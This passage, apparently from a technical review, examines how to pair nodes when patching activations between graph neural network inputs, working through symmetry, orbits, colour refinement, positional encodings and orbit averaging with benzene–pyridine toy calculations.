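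Padding keeps more pairs. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) patched models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so the two texts differed in length. They gave the reasoning and the answer standard closing phrases, then added padding tokens at the left of each segment until the lengths matched. They acknowledge that this can change the model's answer, and they discarded samples whose logit difference (the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers) exceeded 5 in absolute value after alignment. The graph counterpart of a padding token is a masked dummy node, which has the advantage that it doesn't shift other nodes the way padding shifts later tokens, because message passing doesn't use positions.

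*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for reward models, which score the answers of language models. To patch between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, the library cuts the source to the destination's length and copies activations position by position. Nadaf considers this right for answers that share a prompt. But these models read from left to right, so the shared prompt has identical activations in both runs and patching it does nothing. Any effect must come from the answer tokens, which the library pairs by position alone. Applied to graphs, this rule would copy rows until the smaller graph ran out, and the result would depend on the order in which the file lists the nodes. The defensible version is to patch only the nodes of a common substructure and leave the rest unchanged.

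The most elaborate method is interpolation. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used prompts divided into labelled sections, and took the labels as anchors that correspond in both prompts. Suppose that a stretch between two anchors runs from position a to b in the source and from a′ to b′ in the destination. A source position p then maps to

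p′ = a′ + (p − a)/(b − a) × (b′ − a′)

Several source positions can land on the same destination, so this is not a pairing in the one-to-one sense.

In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the model chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. The clean prompt has 166 tokens, 24 of which set an eight-month deadline, and the corrupted prompt omits those 24. The interpolation maps them onto an unrelated section that describes the action to take. Noising had its largest effect at the deadline tokens, while denoising had its largest effect near the end of the prompt, where the model gives its choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that noising disrupts the preference where the model stores the deadline, and denoising restores it where the model reads the deadline out. Another possible explanation for at least part of the difference is that the corrupted prompt has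 no matching tokens to receive the clean deadline activations during denoising.

Interpolation can be applied to chains, but it works poorly. If the ends of ethanol and propanol serve as anchors (a with p, c with s), b maps to position 2.5, halfway between q and r. A branched or ringed graph may have several routes between two anchors, so "halfway" has no single meaning.

### Activations outside the training distribution

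A substitute can also mislead by giving later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. The clearest evidence from patching concerns corrupted inputs. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing a key token with adding large random noise to its vector. When they patched groups of layers in a model recalling facts, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. In a second task, noise largely erased one attention head's normal attention pattern and made the head appear to harm performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. They suggest that the noise gave later layers unfamiliar vectors and so broke the mechanism they were trying to locate. They call their evidence for this explanation tentative, but the explanation fits the results well.

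Nadaf describes zeroing a component as outside the distribution by construction. The library includes a check that fits the mean and covariance of activations from ordinary inputs, then measures how far a patched activation lies from that mean, relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. The check labels a distant activation harmless if the patch has a small effect and suspect if the effect is large. A large effect could still be genuine, so the "suspect" label is only a warning.

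The same check would work on graphs, with separate statistics for each node type and layer. In the toy network, all carbons with at least one neighbour have a value of 3 or more after layer 1, so none of them can have a value of 0. Real carbons do take the mean value, 4, but in a larger network the average of end and middle carbons may not resemble either kind.

Checking nodes one at a time would miss some mismatches. After denoising with p left at 3, q also holds 3, the value of a carbon at the end of a chain. Both values are ordinary, but q has two neighbours, and no carbon with two neighbours holds 3 after layer 1. Removing p fixes this, but changing its value can't.

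Removal has a similar problem, which researchers who evaluate graph explanations have discussed at length. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) argues that a good explanation can score poorly on a removal test because the network may generalise badly to graphs with parts missing. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and the argument favours its own method, which such tests suit badly. But others have changed the tests to address the concern, and Di Mauro and colleagues cite evaluation methods that retrain or fine-tune the network on graphs with parts removed. A patching experiment can't use that remedy, because retraining would replace the network under study.

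However, experimenters can choose carefully which atoms to remove. Removing carbon p from propanol leaves ethanol, an ordinary molecule, but removing the oxygen from dimethyl ether leaves two carbons with no bond between them, which a network trained on connected molecules has never had as input. In that case it is safer to keep the atom, run the experiment once with its activation unchanged and again with resampled activations, and report how much the results differ.

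## Do symmetric nodes make the pairing ambiguous?

Symmetric nodes can have several equally good partners. Benzene, without its hydrogens, is a ring of six carbons joined by identical bonds, and changing one carbon to nitrogen gives pyridine. If the experimenter kept the edit log, each position in the ring pairs with itself. Without the log, there are 12 ways to pair the two rings that preserve every bond. Each requires one relabelling, so all 12 tie on graph edit distance.

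Whether the choice of pairing matters depends on what the experimenter copies and which of the two graphs is symmetric. The claims about patching below are based on derivation and worked examples, not published experiments.

### Automorphisms and orbits

An automorphism is a renumbering of a graph's nodes that maps every edge to an edge, leaving the graph unchanged. For labelled graphs, *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2025) specifies that it must also preserve the node and edge labels. The renumbering that moves nothing always counts as an automorphism. In benzene, atom 1 can go to any of six places. Atom 2 must then go to one of the two places next to atom 1's new place, which fixes the other four atoms. Benzene therefore has 6 × 2 = 12 automorphisms, six rotations and six reflections.

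A node's orbit is the set of nodes that automorphisms can map it to. Benzene's six atoms form a single orbit. We number pyridine's atoms 1′ to 6′ around the ring, starting with the nitrogen. Its only automorphisms are the identity and the reflection that keeps 1′ and 4′ in place, so its orbits are {1′}, {2′, 6′}, {3′, 5′} and {4′}.

The number of automorphisms depends on how the file describes the molecule. If it lists benzene's bonds as alternately single and double instead of marking all six as aromatic, only 6 of the 12 automorphisms remain, although the atoms still form one orbit. Ball and Geyer-Schulz (2018), in *How Symmetric Are Real-World Graphs?*, note that each added label or weight is a constraint that can remove automorphisms but never create them. Adding atoms can create automorphisms, as in ethanol, which has only the identity without its hydrogens but 3! × 2! = 12 automorphisms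 with them, because the three hydrogens on one carbon can be swapped with each other, as can the two on the other carbon.

### Why symmetric nodes have equal activations

Let P be the matrix that carries out an automorphism. The graph stays the same, so PX = X and PAPᵀ = A. Substituting both into the equivariance condition F(PX, PAPᵀ) = P F(X, A) gives

F(X, A) = P F(X, A)

Reordering the rows of the activation table by P therefore leaves the table unchanged, so every node must have the same activation as the node it moves to. This means that all nodes in an orbit have equal activations, at every layer and for any weights. *Pard* (2024), a paper on graph generation, proves this for nodes and edges in any equivariant network.

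Suppose that nodes w and x are in the same orbit of the source graph. The patch writes the same vector into v whether f(v) is w or x. Swapping symmetric source nodes therefore doesn't change any node patch, even if the experimenter swaps only two nodes and leaves the rest of the pairing unchanged.

Symmetry in the destination graph needs a separate argument, because writing a vector into atom 1 of benzene and writing it into atom 2 are different interventions. An automorphism that carries atom 1 to atom 2 leaves the graph and all the unpatched activations unchanged, but moves the written vector to atom 2. Since the remaining layers are equivariant and the graph-level output is invariant, both patches have the same effect on that output. If a patch covers several nodes, the argument requires a single automorphism that moves all of them together, so patching two neighbouring atoms of benzene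 need not have the same effect as patching two opposite ones.

### A stronger result for message passing

Message-passing networks give equal activations to many nodes that no automorphism connects. Colour refinement identifies them. A node's first colour, c_0(v), is its input label, and each round refines it:

c_{l+1}(v) = (c_l(v), the collection of pairs (c_l(u), e_uv) over all neighbours u of v)

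The collection records repeats but not order. Two nodes with the same colour after l rounds have identical unfolding trees of height l, so they have equal activations after layer l, even if they belong to different graphs.

In pyridine, the toy network's values separate at the same rate as the colours:

| Atoms of pyridine | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1′ (nitrogen) | 2 | 6 | 22 |
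| 2′ and 6′ | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 3′ and 5′ | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| 4′ | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The atoms have two colours at the start, three after one round of colour refinement, and four after two. After layer 1, atoms 3′, 4′ and 5′ are interchangeable as patching sources, even though no symmetry maps 4′ to another atom. In benzene, every atom has the same value at each step, first 1, then 4, then 16.

In both a ring of six identical nodes and a graph made of two separate triangles, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on, so all 12 nodes always share the same colour. Patching between the two graphs therefore has no effect at any layer, under any pairing. *Automorphic Equivalence-aware Graph Neural Network* (2020) uses the same kind of argument to show that networks of any depth fail to distinguish certain nodes. A message-passing network whose input lists only atoms and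 bonds also gives the same output for two real molecules, decalin (two six-rings that share a bond) and bicyclopentyl (two five-rings joined by a bond), so there is no difference for patching to explain.

But two nodes can have equal activations without having the same colour. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started from random features or random edges and adjusted them by gradient descent until the activations at a chosen layer matched those of a reference graph. The resulting graphs differed greatly from the reference, and their features differed more when the matched layer was deeper. This happens partly because ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so many inputs give the same output. A patch between two nodes may therefore have no effect because of something the trained network discards rather than a symmetry of the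 graphs.

### Noising and denoising the ring

The graph-level output is again the sum of all values after the second toy layer, which is 96 for benzene and 112 for pyridine. Each atom's layer-1 value counts twice in its own update and once in each of its two neighbours' updates, so raising it by 1 raises the output by 4.

Denoising after layer 1 copies from benzene, where every atom has the value 4. All 12 pairings therefore write 4 into each atom of pyridine and produce the same effects.

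Noising copies from pyridine, where the values are 6, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Across the 12 pairings, each clean atom receives from each corrupted atom exactly twice. Atom 1 of benzene therefore gets 6 in two pairings, 5 in four and 4 in six, and the effect of noising it is +8, +4 or 0. A table that lists the results by clean atom would change with the pairing, but one that lists them by corrupted atom would not:

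| | 1′ | 2′ | 3′ | 4′ | 5′ | 6′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value after layer 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Effect of copying it into benzene | +8 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Effect of overwriting it with benzene's 4 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The middle row is fixed because benzene's atoms form one orbit, so a given vector has the same effect on the graph-level output wherever it lands. If the clean graph has several orbits, the effect depends on the source node and on the orbit of the destination, but not on which member of that orbit receives the patch. (Pairings can also tie without any symmetry, as they did for 2-methoxyethanol, and then the destinations may lie in different orbits.)

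The network in this experiment can't distinguish atom 4 of benzene from the other carbons, so it makes more sense to report an effect for the nitrogen, for the atoms next to it, and so on. Averaging the effects over the 12 pairings would give every clean atom the same number.

When the output is read from a single node, the result can depend on the pairing. Suppose the output is the value at atom 1 of benzene after layer 2. Copying the nitrogen's 6 into atom 1 raises this output by 4, copying it into a neighbour of atom 1 raises it by 2, and copying it into any other atom has no effect. The experimenter can avoid this dependence by choosing the output atom in pyridine, such as the one opposite the nitrogen, and measuring the output at whichever benzene atom is paired with it.

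### Choosing partners one node at a time

The 12 pairings are equivalent because each one places the whole ring at once. A method that chooses each node's partner separately can produce many more pairings. Any cost computed from the two graphs alone is the same for all six atoms of benzene, so the rows of the cost table are identical and all 720 complete pairings tie. The Hungarian algorithm returns an arbitrary one of these, and only 12 of them keep every bond.

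When all six atoms are noised at once, the choice of pairing changes the second layer's values. With a pairing that keeps the bonds, benzene's layer-1 values become 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, 5, and the second layer gives 22, 20, 17, 16, 17, 20, as in pyridine. Another of the tied pairings puts the same layer-1 values in the order 6, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, and the second layer gives 20, 19, 18, 18, 18, 19. The two second-layer sums are equal, but only because the toy network is linear and every atom in the ring has two neighbours. If the readout took the largest value instead, the outputs would be 22 and 20. Of the 720 pairings, 72 put a 5 on each side of the 6, as in pyridine. The other 648 produce an arrangement of values that doesn't occur in either run.

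Drug researchers have measured how often this kind of ambiguity changes a result. Bell and Zhang (2019), in *DockRMSD*, compared 3,430 pairs of predicted positions for the same molecule, using the root mean square distance between corresponding atoms. Pairing the atoms by file order overstated the distance in 1,321 comparisons (38.5%), because a symmetric molecule had turned over or one of its symmetric groups had rotated. In one case, the correct pairing reduced the distance from 10.74 to 3.42 ångströms. The Hungarian algorithm, restricted only to matching atoms of the same element, gave a distance below the true minimum in 95.3% of comparisons, because it used pairings that did not preserve the molecule's bonds.

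Those distances are between positions in space, not activations, so the percentages don't carry over to patching, though the solution does. For each atom, Bell and Zhang list the candidates that have the same element and the same surroundings up to two bonds away. They then build the pairing one atom at a time, rejecting any choice that reuses an atom or breaks a bond with an atom already in the pairing.

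*Learning symmetry-aware atom mapping in chemical reactions through deep graph matching* (Astero and Rousu, 2024) describes a smaller case. To follow a chemical reaction, chemists match each atom of the starting molecules with an atom of the products. In the paper's example, carbons 1 and 5 are equivalent, and so are carbons 2 and 4. Each pair can be matched in two ways, which gives four mappings, but two of them imply extra bond changes. The remaining two are equally good, and no mapping method can determine which is correct.

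Astero and Rousu's matcher, which treats equivalent atoms as interchangeable, paired 97.3% of atoms correctly on average. They credit symmetry detection with improving its accuracy, but some of that gain may come from no longer counting swaps of equivalent atoms as errors. *SNAC* (2021), which proposes a score for network alignment methods, reports that symmetric nodes distort the usual accuracy measure because it counts such swaps as errors. A researcher who checks a pairing against a known answer should accept any pairing that differs from that answer only by an automorphism of the whole graph.

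### Values that belong to pairs of nodes

Edge activations and attention scores depend on two nodes together, so they can differ between two pairs of nodes even when the individual nodes' orbits match. If a pairing matches benzene's atom 2 with 2′ but its atom 3 with 5′, the node patches are the same as with the edit log, because 3′ and 5′ share an orbit. But the bond between atoms 2 and 3 now corresponds to the pair 2′ and 5′, which are on opposite sides of pyridine and have no bond, so a message-passing network has no message there to copy.

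A graph transformer has an attention score for every pair of nodes, so this patch would run without an error. The copied score is correct if scores depend only on the node vectors, because 3′ and 5′ have the same vector. But many graph transformers also adjust scores for the distance between nodes, and in those the patch gives two neighbouring atoms a score computed for two opposite atoms.

*On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations* (2019) calls the stricter condition joint isomorphism, which holds for two sets of nodes when a single automorphism maps one set to the other. The sets {2′, 3′} and {6′, 5′} are jointly isomorphic because the reflection maps one to the other, but {2′, 3′} and {2′, 5′} are not. If the experimenter applies the same automorphism to all the source nodes, the node vectors, edge values and attention scores all stay correct.

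A graph's edges can differ even when its nodes are all symmetric. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (Shao, Käfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a triangular prism, which is two triangles joined by three edges. All six nodes are in one orbit, but no automorphism maps a triangle edge to a joining edge. An ordinary message-passing network computes each message from the vectors at the edge's two ends, so without edge features all nine edges carry the same message, and it doesn't matter which one the experimenter copies. The choice matters if the network represents the two kinds of edge differently, which it may be able to do if it builds a separate vector for each pair of nodes, as the protein-folding models do.

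### When only the matched part is symmetric

Matching by common substructure can cause errors when the shared fragment is symmetric. Toluene is a benzene ring with a carbon attached, and aniline is the same ring with a nitrogen attached. If elements must match, their largest common substructure is the ring alone, which can be matched between the two molecules in 12 ways. Only two of these align the positions where the groups attach. The ring has 12 automorphisms but toluene has only two, so the result about orbits covers only swapping the two sides of the ring.

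After the first toy layer, the ring carbon that holds the attached group has a value of 5 in toluene and 6 in aniline. The other ring carbons hold 4 in both. Noising toluene's ring atoms one at a time gives:

| Attached groups | Number of pairings | Effect at the carbon that holds the group | Effects at the other ring carbons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2 | +5 | 0 at all five |
| Not aligned | 10 | −5 | +8 at one, 0 at four |

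Aniline's output is 125 and toluene's is 114, so the two aligned pairings move the output in the right direction at the carbon where the molecules differ. The other ten reverse the sign and create a second effect elsewhere in the ring. A program that returns the first match it finds may return any of the 12.

Edit distance resolves this tie because it also counts the attached group and its bond. An aligned pairing takes one edit, a relabelling. Any other pairing that also pairs the attached atoms takes three, because it also requires deleting one bond and inserting another. A researcher who prefers the common substructure can get the same result by listing all 12 matches and discarding those that misplace the attached group.

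### How far an edit reaches

Under identity pairing, a change to one node's features spreads at most one step per layer, because each layer passes information only between neighbours. In a ring, the change therefore reaches at most 2l + 1 atoms after layer l.

Pyridine follows this pattern exactly. After layer 1, only the nitrogen and its two neighbours differ from benzene, where every atom has the value 4. After layer 2, the values around the ring, starting at the nitrogen, are 22, 20, 17, 16, 17 and 20. Benzene's atoms all have the value 16, so only the atom opposite the nitrogen still matches. After layer 3, that atom has the value 66 and benzene's atoms have 64, so every atom now differs.

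The choice among the 12 pairings therefore matters more at deeper layers. At the input, 10 of the 12 give a particular clean atom the value it already has. That number falls to six after layer 1, two after layer 2, and zero after layer 3. In a larger molecule, the pairing within a symmetric group beyond the reach of the edit doesn't matter, because every patch there replaces a value with an equal one even if the experimenter swaps equivalent atoms.

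An edge edit takes effect one layer later. Deleting the bond between atoms 1 and 2 of benzene changes nothing at the input, and after layer 1 only those two atoms have changed, from 4 to 3. After layer l, the difference lies within l − 1 steps of an end of the deleted bond. In a GCN, the weight of each message depends on the number of neighbours, so deleting an edge also changes the messages its ends send to their other neighbours, and the difference reaches one step further.

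### What breaks these results

The proofs assume that the network receives only the graph and its features, and that symmetric nodes have the same features. Positional encodings, extra inputs that describe where each node sits in the graph, often violate the second assumption.

A common kind of positional encoding uses eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, the matrix with each node's degree on the diagonal and −1 for every edge. For a chain of three identical atoms, one eigenvector is (1, 0, −1). Used as a feature, it gives the two ends opposite values, so their activations are no longer equal. Its negative, (−1, 0, 1), is just as valid, and which one the solver returns can change when someone edits an edge or lists the atoms in a different order. If the sign flips between the clean and corrupted runs, pairing each end atom with itself copies in the encoding of the opposite end.

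The problem is worse for rings. In benzene, two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, and together they give atom k the encoding (cos(60°k + φ), sin(60°k + φ)), up to scale and reflection, where the angle φ is arbitrary. The six atoms then have six different inputs, so denoising from benzene no longer writes the same vector under all 12 pairings. Two runs on the same molecule can also give different results if φ differs.

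Other encodings preserve the symmetry between nodes in an orbit but separate nodes that colour refinement cannot. For example, the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after three steps is 0 in the six-ring and 1/4 in a triangle. If this probability is an input feature, patching between the ring and the triangles can have an effect, and an edit can change the input of nodes several steps away.

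Researchers add random identifiers to nodes to remove the symmetry. *Generalized Equivariance and Preferential Labeling for GNN Node Classification* (2021) explains that if all four nodes of a four-ring start with the same vector, an equivariant network must give them all the same output, even when the task requires different ones. The position numbers in the seven-task network that He and colleagues studied have a similar effect, because once every node has its own number, the only automorphism of the clean graph is the identity, whatever its edges.

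Dropout, which randomly discards parts of the input or the network, also breaks symmetry. Shao and colleagues use it for this in a network that predicts missing edges. All the edges in a ring of eight nodes are equivalent, but deleting one leaves a chain of seven edges whose middle edge has no equivalent. Researchers normally switch dropout off after training. If it stays on during patching, symmetric nodes can have different activations, and so can the same node in two runs on the same graph.

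Global attention is equivariant, so nodes in the same orbit still have equal activations, but it removes the limit on how far an edit's effect can spread in one layer. Suppose the first toy layer also added the mean of all the starting values to every atom. The mean is 1 in benzene and 7/6 in pyridine, so all six atoms would differ between the two molecules after one layer. Nodes in different graphs could then have different activations even if their surroundings matched to any depth. Normalising over the whole graph and adding a hub node connected to every other node have similar effects.

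### How common are symmetric nodes?

Most molecules in the datasets researchers have examined have some symmetry. Kim and colleagues report that more than half of the molecules in ZINC250k, a standard dataset for training molecule generators, have an automorphism besides the identity, and that 18% have four or more, counting the identity. For the drug-like molecules in PDBBind, a database of molecules bound to proteins, *FABind+* (2024) gives a mean of 10.1 automorphisms. A few highly symmetric molecules raise that mean, since 58.8% have at most two automorphisms and 75.9% have at most four.

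Ball and Geyer-Schulz examined 902 graphs of many kinds from an online repository and found symmetry in about 70% of them. In the largest group, graphs built from proteins with labelled nodes, 479 of 575 were symmetric. In a set of 36 randomly generated graphs, none were symmetric, which fits the theory that large random graphs rarely have any symmetry.

The number of automorphisms is a poor guide to how many nodes are affected. If 15 nodes of a 100-node graph are freely interchangeable and the rest are fixed, the graph has 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, automorphisms. Ball and Geyer-Schulz therefore prefer a measure based on the number of orbits:

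redundancy = 1 − (number of orbits − 1)/(number of nodes − 1)

Benzene scores 1 and pyridine, with four orbits, scores 0.4. The median score in their collection was 0.0625, and more than 80% of the graphs scored below 0.2. A score of 0.1 means that between 10% and 20% of the nodes have an equivalent elsewhere in the graph. So in most of these graphs, symmetry makes the pairing ambiguous for only a minority of nodes.

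In large networks, symmetric nodes tend to form small groups. *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (2018) describes a core of nodes that no automorphism moves, surrounded by many small symmetric patterns. *On Automorphism Groups of Networks* (2007) traces much of the symmetry to tree-like branches, such as several nodes connected only to the same hub, and to groups in which every node has an edge to every other.

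Shao and colleagues count edges instead, treating an edge as ambiguous if a message-passing network can't distinguish it from at least one other edge. Their scores for seven networks range from 0.001 for a protein association network to 0.505 for a scientific collaboration network. These are upper limits on the true proportions, because Shao and colleagues' rescaling can only increase the scores and they ignored node features, which would distinguish some of the edges.

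Finding the symmetric nodes takes little time, so an experimenter can compute the orbits of both graphs before patching and list the nodes whose partners are ambiguous. *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* computed the symmetries of networks with up to several million nodes in a few seconds.

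## Does averaging over equivalent pairings solve the problem?

An experimenter who finds 12 equally good pairings of benzene and pyridine can use all 12 and average the results instead of choosing one. The idea is well established in research on equivariant networks, but no published patching experiment appears to average over pairings of graph nodes. The claims about patching below therefore rest on derivation and worked examples.

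Orbit averaging means averaging over all the pairings obtained by combining one pairing f with the automorphisms of the clean graph. Each automorphism g moves node v to a symmetric position g(v), so the pairing f∘g matches v with f(g(v)). For example, if f pairs each atom k of benzene with atom k′ of pyridine, the 12 automorphisms of benzene produce the 12 pairings that preserve every bond.

Averaging over equivalent pairings matters only for noising, because in denoising the clean graph is the source and all nodes in an orbit supply the same vector. If the pairing f leaves part of an orbit unpaired, a node v in that orbit has no partner under some of the equivalent pairings, and the experimenter has to state whether those pairings count as zero effect or are left out of the average.

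### Two averages that can disagree

With N automorphisms, the experimenter can average the source activations and patch once, replacing h_l(v) with

(1/N) × sum over g of h'_l(f(g(v)))

or patch with each pairing separately and average the effects:

(1/N) × sum over g of (effect of noising v under f∘g)

Suppose the experimenter noises atom 1 of benzene after layer 1, where its activation is 4. Across the 12 pairings, atom 1 receives the activation of each of pyridine's six atoms equally often. These activations are 6, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 5. If the output is the sum after layer 2, each unit added to atom 1 raises the output by 4, so the six possible effects are 8, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a mean of 8/3. Patching in the mean activation once also gives 8/3, because that mean is 14/3, which is 2/3 above the clean value.

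Now let the output be max(0, total − 100), as in a network that flags a molecule only when its total exceeds some threshold. Benzene's total is 96, so its output is 0.

| Value written into atom 1 | Share of pairings | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/6 | 104 | 4 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 96 | 0 |
| 14/3, the average activation | one patch for all | 98.7 | 0 |

Averaging the effects gives 4/6 = 2/3, but averaging the activations gives 0. The two results can differ when the output is a nonlinear function of the patched activation. If the function is convex, as it is here, Jensen's inequality implies that averaging the effects gives a result at least as large as averaging the activations. If the output is smooth and the activation is a single number, the gap is roughly half the output's second derivative times the variance of the source values.

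Trained networks can be far from linear between two inputs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that noising and denoising a component have the same effect, up to sign, if the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) between the clean and corrupted runs. In GPT-2 medium, on one standard task, the ranking of attention heads by noising effect had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by denoising effect.

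First-order attribution patching makes the two averages agree. Its estimate is the change in activation times the slope of the output, which is linear in the source activation, so it doesn't matter when one averages. With the threshold, the slope at 96 is zero, so both averages are 0. They agree because the approximation leaves out the bend, and it therefore misses the effect of the nitrogen's vector entirely. *AtP* (2024) describes a similar false negative in language models, where the gradient is a poor guide to saturated attention, and recomputes the attention weights instead.

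The agreement also requires a slope that doesn't depend on the pairing. The score that He and colleagues use doesn't guarantee this, because its loss depends on the pairing too.

### How many runs averaging takes

Averaging effects at one node usually takes fewer than N runs. A patch's effect depends only on the vector written, so each distinct source vector needs one run, with the result weighted by that vector's share of the pairings. Benzene has three distinct values, but writing 4 changes nothing, so it needs only two runs. Even in a graph with 15 freely interchangeable nodes and 15! automorphisms, patching one of those nodes takes at most 15 runs.

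Patching a set of nodes takes more care than patching one, because the same pairing must supply all the vectors. Suppose the experimenter noises atoms 1 and 2 of benzene at once and keeps the threshold. The 12 pairings place these neighbouring atoms on each of pyridine's six bonds, in both directions. A third of the pairings write a 6 and a 5, a third write a 5 and a 4, and a third write two 4s. The outputs are 8, 0 and 0 respectively, so the average effect is 8/3.

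Both shortcuts give a different answer. Adding the two single-atom averages gives 4/3, and drawing a vector for each atom independently gives 7/3. Some of the independent draws write a 6 into both atoms, as if pyridine had two nitrogens.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The interactions can be large. In GPT-2 small, corrupting all 144 attention heads lowered the output measure by 3.68, less than corrupting only the 26 heads of a known circuit did.

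For sets of nodes, the experimenter therefore has to enumerate whole pairings or sample them. Each sample should be one automorphism, drawn uniformly and applied to every node in the set. The standard error of the estimated average is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the square root of the number of samples. For a single atom of benzene with the sum readout, the standard deviation is about 3.0, so 20 random pairings would estimate the average effect of 8/3 with a standard error of about 0.7.

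### Group averaging in equivariant learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same operation to make a network respect a symmetry. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, write it as

ψ(X) = (1/|G|) × sum over g in G of φ(g⁻¹·X)

where φ is any function, such as a network, and G is a finite group of symmetries. The average ψ is invariant under G even if φ isn't. They credit the method to Yarotsky and to Murphy and colleagues, and *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024) likewise traces it to Yarotsky.

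For a graph of n nodes, G normally contains all n! renumberings, far too many to sum over. Puny and colleagues replace G with a frame, a smaller set of renumberings that depends on the input and still gives exact invariance. If the graph is symmetric, renumberings that differ by an automorphism produce the same input. Each distinct input then needs only one evaluation, just as patching one node needs only one run per distinct source vector.

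Puny and colleagues also show that sampling uniformly from the frame gives each distinct input the same probability. But *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) points out that sampling loses exact symmetry. In the ring, the exact average is 8/3 for all six atoms, but separate samples would usually give each atom a slightly different average.

The closest precedent for averaging patching effects is *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023), which averages an explanation of a model's output over symmetric versions of the input. In tests on heart recordings and images of clothing, concept-based explanations became steadily more invariant as the number of sampled symmetries increased, and perfectly invariant when the sample included every symmetry.

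However, they want the score for an individual input feature to move with that feature when a symmetry moves it. Patching effects on nodes are scores of this kind, and in an equivariant network they already move with their nodes under any renumbering that keeps the same nodes paired. Equivariance therefore holds without orbit averaging, which instead addresses the experimenter's uncertainty about the pairing.

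Crabbé and van der Schaar also warn that enforcing invariance on an explanation only makes sense if the model is invariant. For patching, this means finding the automorphisms of the network's full input, including positional encodings, which can break benzene's symmetry. Approximate invariance may not be enough. In one image network they followed through training, the gradients lost their equivariance even though the predictions stayed almost invariant. This is a particular concern for attribution patching, which uses gradients.

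### Opposite effects cancel

Suppose dimethyl ether is the clean graph and ethanol is the corrupted one, with each atom paired with itself. The ether's two carbons, a and b, form one orbit, and both have the value 4 after the first toy layer. In ethanol, a has the value 3 and b has 5. Noising a changes the ether's summed output by −3, and noising b changes it by +3. The other equivalent pairing swaps the two carbons' partners, which also swaps the two effects. Either form of averaging therefore gives exactly 0 at both carbons, and a researcher would conclude that they don't matter at this layer, although each patch changes the output.

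Haklay and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation across token positions. They used attribution patching to rank the connections in GPT-2 small on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They ranked the connections once by summing absolute scores over positions, which rules out cancellation, and once by summing signed scores over positions and then taking the absolute value of each total.

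Haklay and colleagues found that the two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data, and those lists differed by only 3.9%. Cancellation therefore changed which connections looked most important, by much more than the variation between samples. These percentages were measured for positions in a language model and may not carry over to symmetric nodes.

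Taking absolute values introduces a different error, because a connection with small scores at many positions can outrank one with a large score at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by only their largest absolute score across positions, the top 1% differed by 17.5% from the list based on summed absolute scores, compared with 3.6% in the control. In the ether, averaging absolute effects would give 3 at both carbons and lose the signs.

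They address this by separating positions by role. A schema divides every prompt into labelled spans that cover the whole text in a fixed order, and each connection gets a separate score for each span, or for each pair of spans if it crosses positions. The method still sums scores within a span, so those scores can cancel, and the choice of spans therefore matters.

For prompts about the years of a war, one schema written by a language model put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while a human-designed schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Haklay and colleagues found that the coarser schema's small circuits reproduced the model's answers less well, although its larger circuits did better.

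A graph's nodes have no fixed order, but nodes in the same orbit have the same structural role. If the experimenter groups single-node patches by the orbits of their source and destination nodes, all the patches in a group have the same effect on a graph-level output, so their effects cannot cancel when averaged.

Averaging also goes wrong if the pairings tie without being equivalent. With toluene and aniline, noising the carbon that holds the attached group had an effect of +5 under the two aligned matches and −5 under the other ten. The average is −10/3, which has the wrong sign.

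### Activations that no node has

Averaging can also give an activation that the network never produces. The toy network starts from whole numbers and only doubles and adds them, so no atom in any molecule can have an activation of 14/3.

In a network with ReLUs, an average can have different consequences from every activation that went into it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small circuit that recognises class A by a positive score:

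score = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The two class-A activations in their example, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), score 0.25 and 0.5. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores 0, the same as class B. Patching in the average would therefore suggest that these activations carry no information about class A.

Grant and colleagues built the circuit to show a different failure. They add the difference between the two class means to a class-B activation. In one of their two cases, this activates the third unit, which is inactive for every natural activation in the example, and that unit alone flips the decision. A plain average can't do this in the next layer, because a ReLU unit that is inactive for each of several vectors is also inactive for their average. However, averaging can deactivate units that were active for some of the averaged vectors,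 as the example shows.

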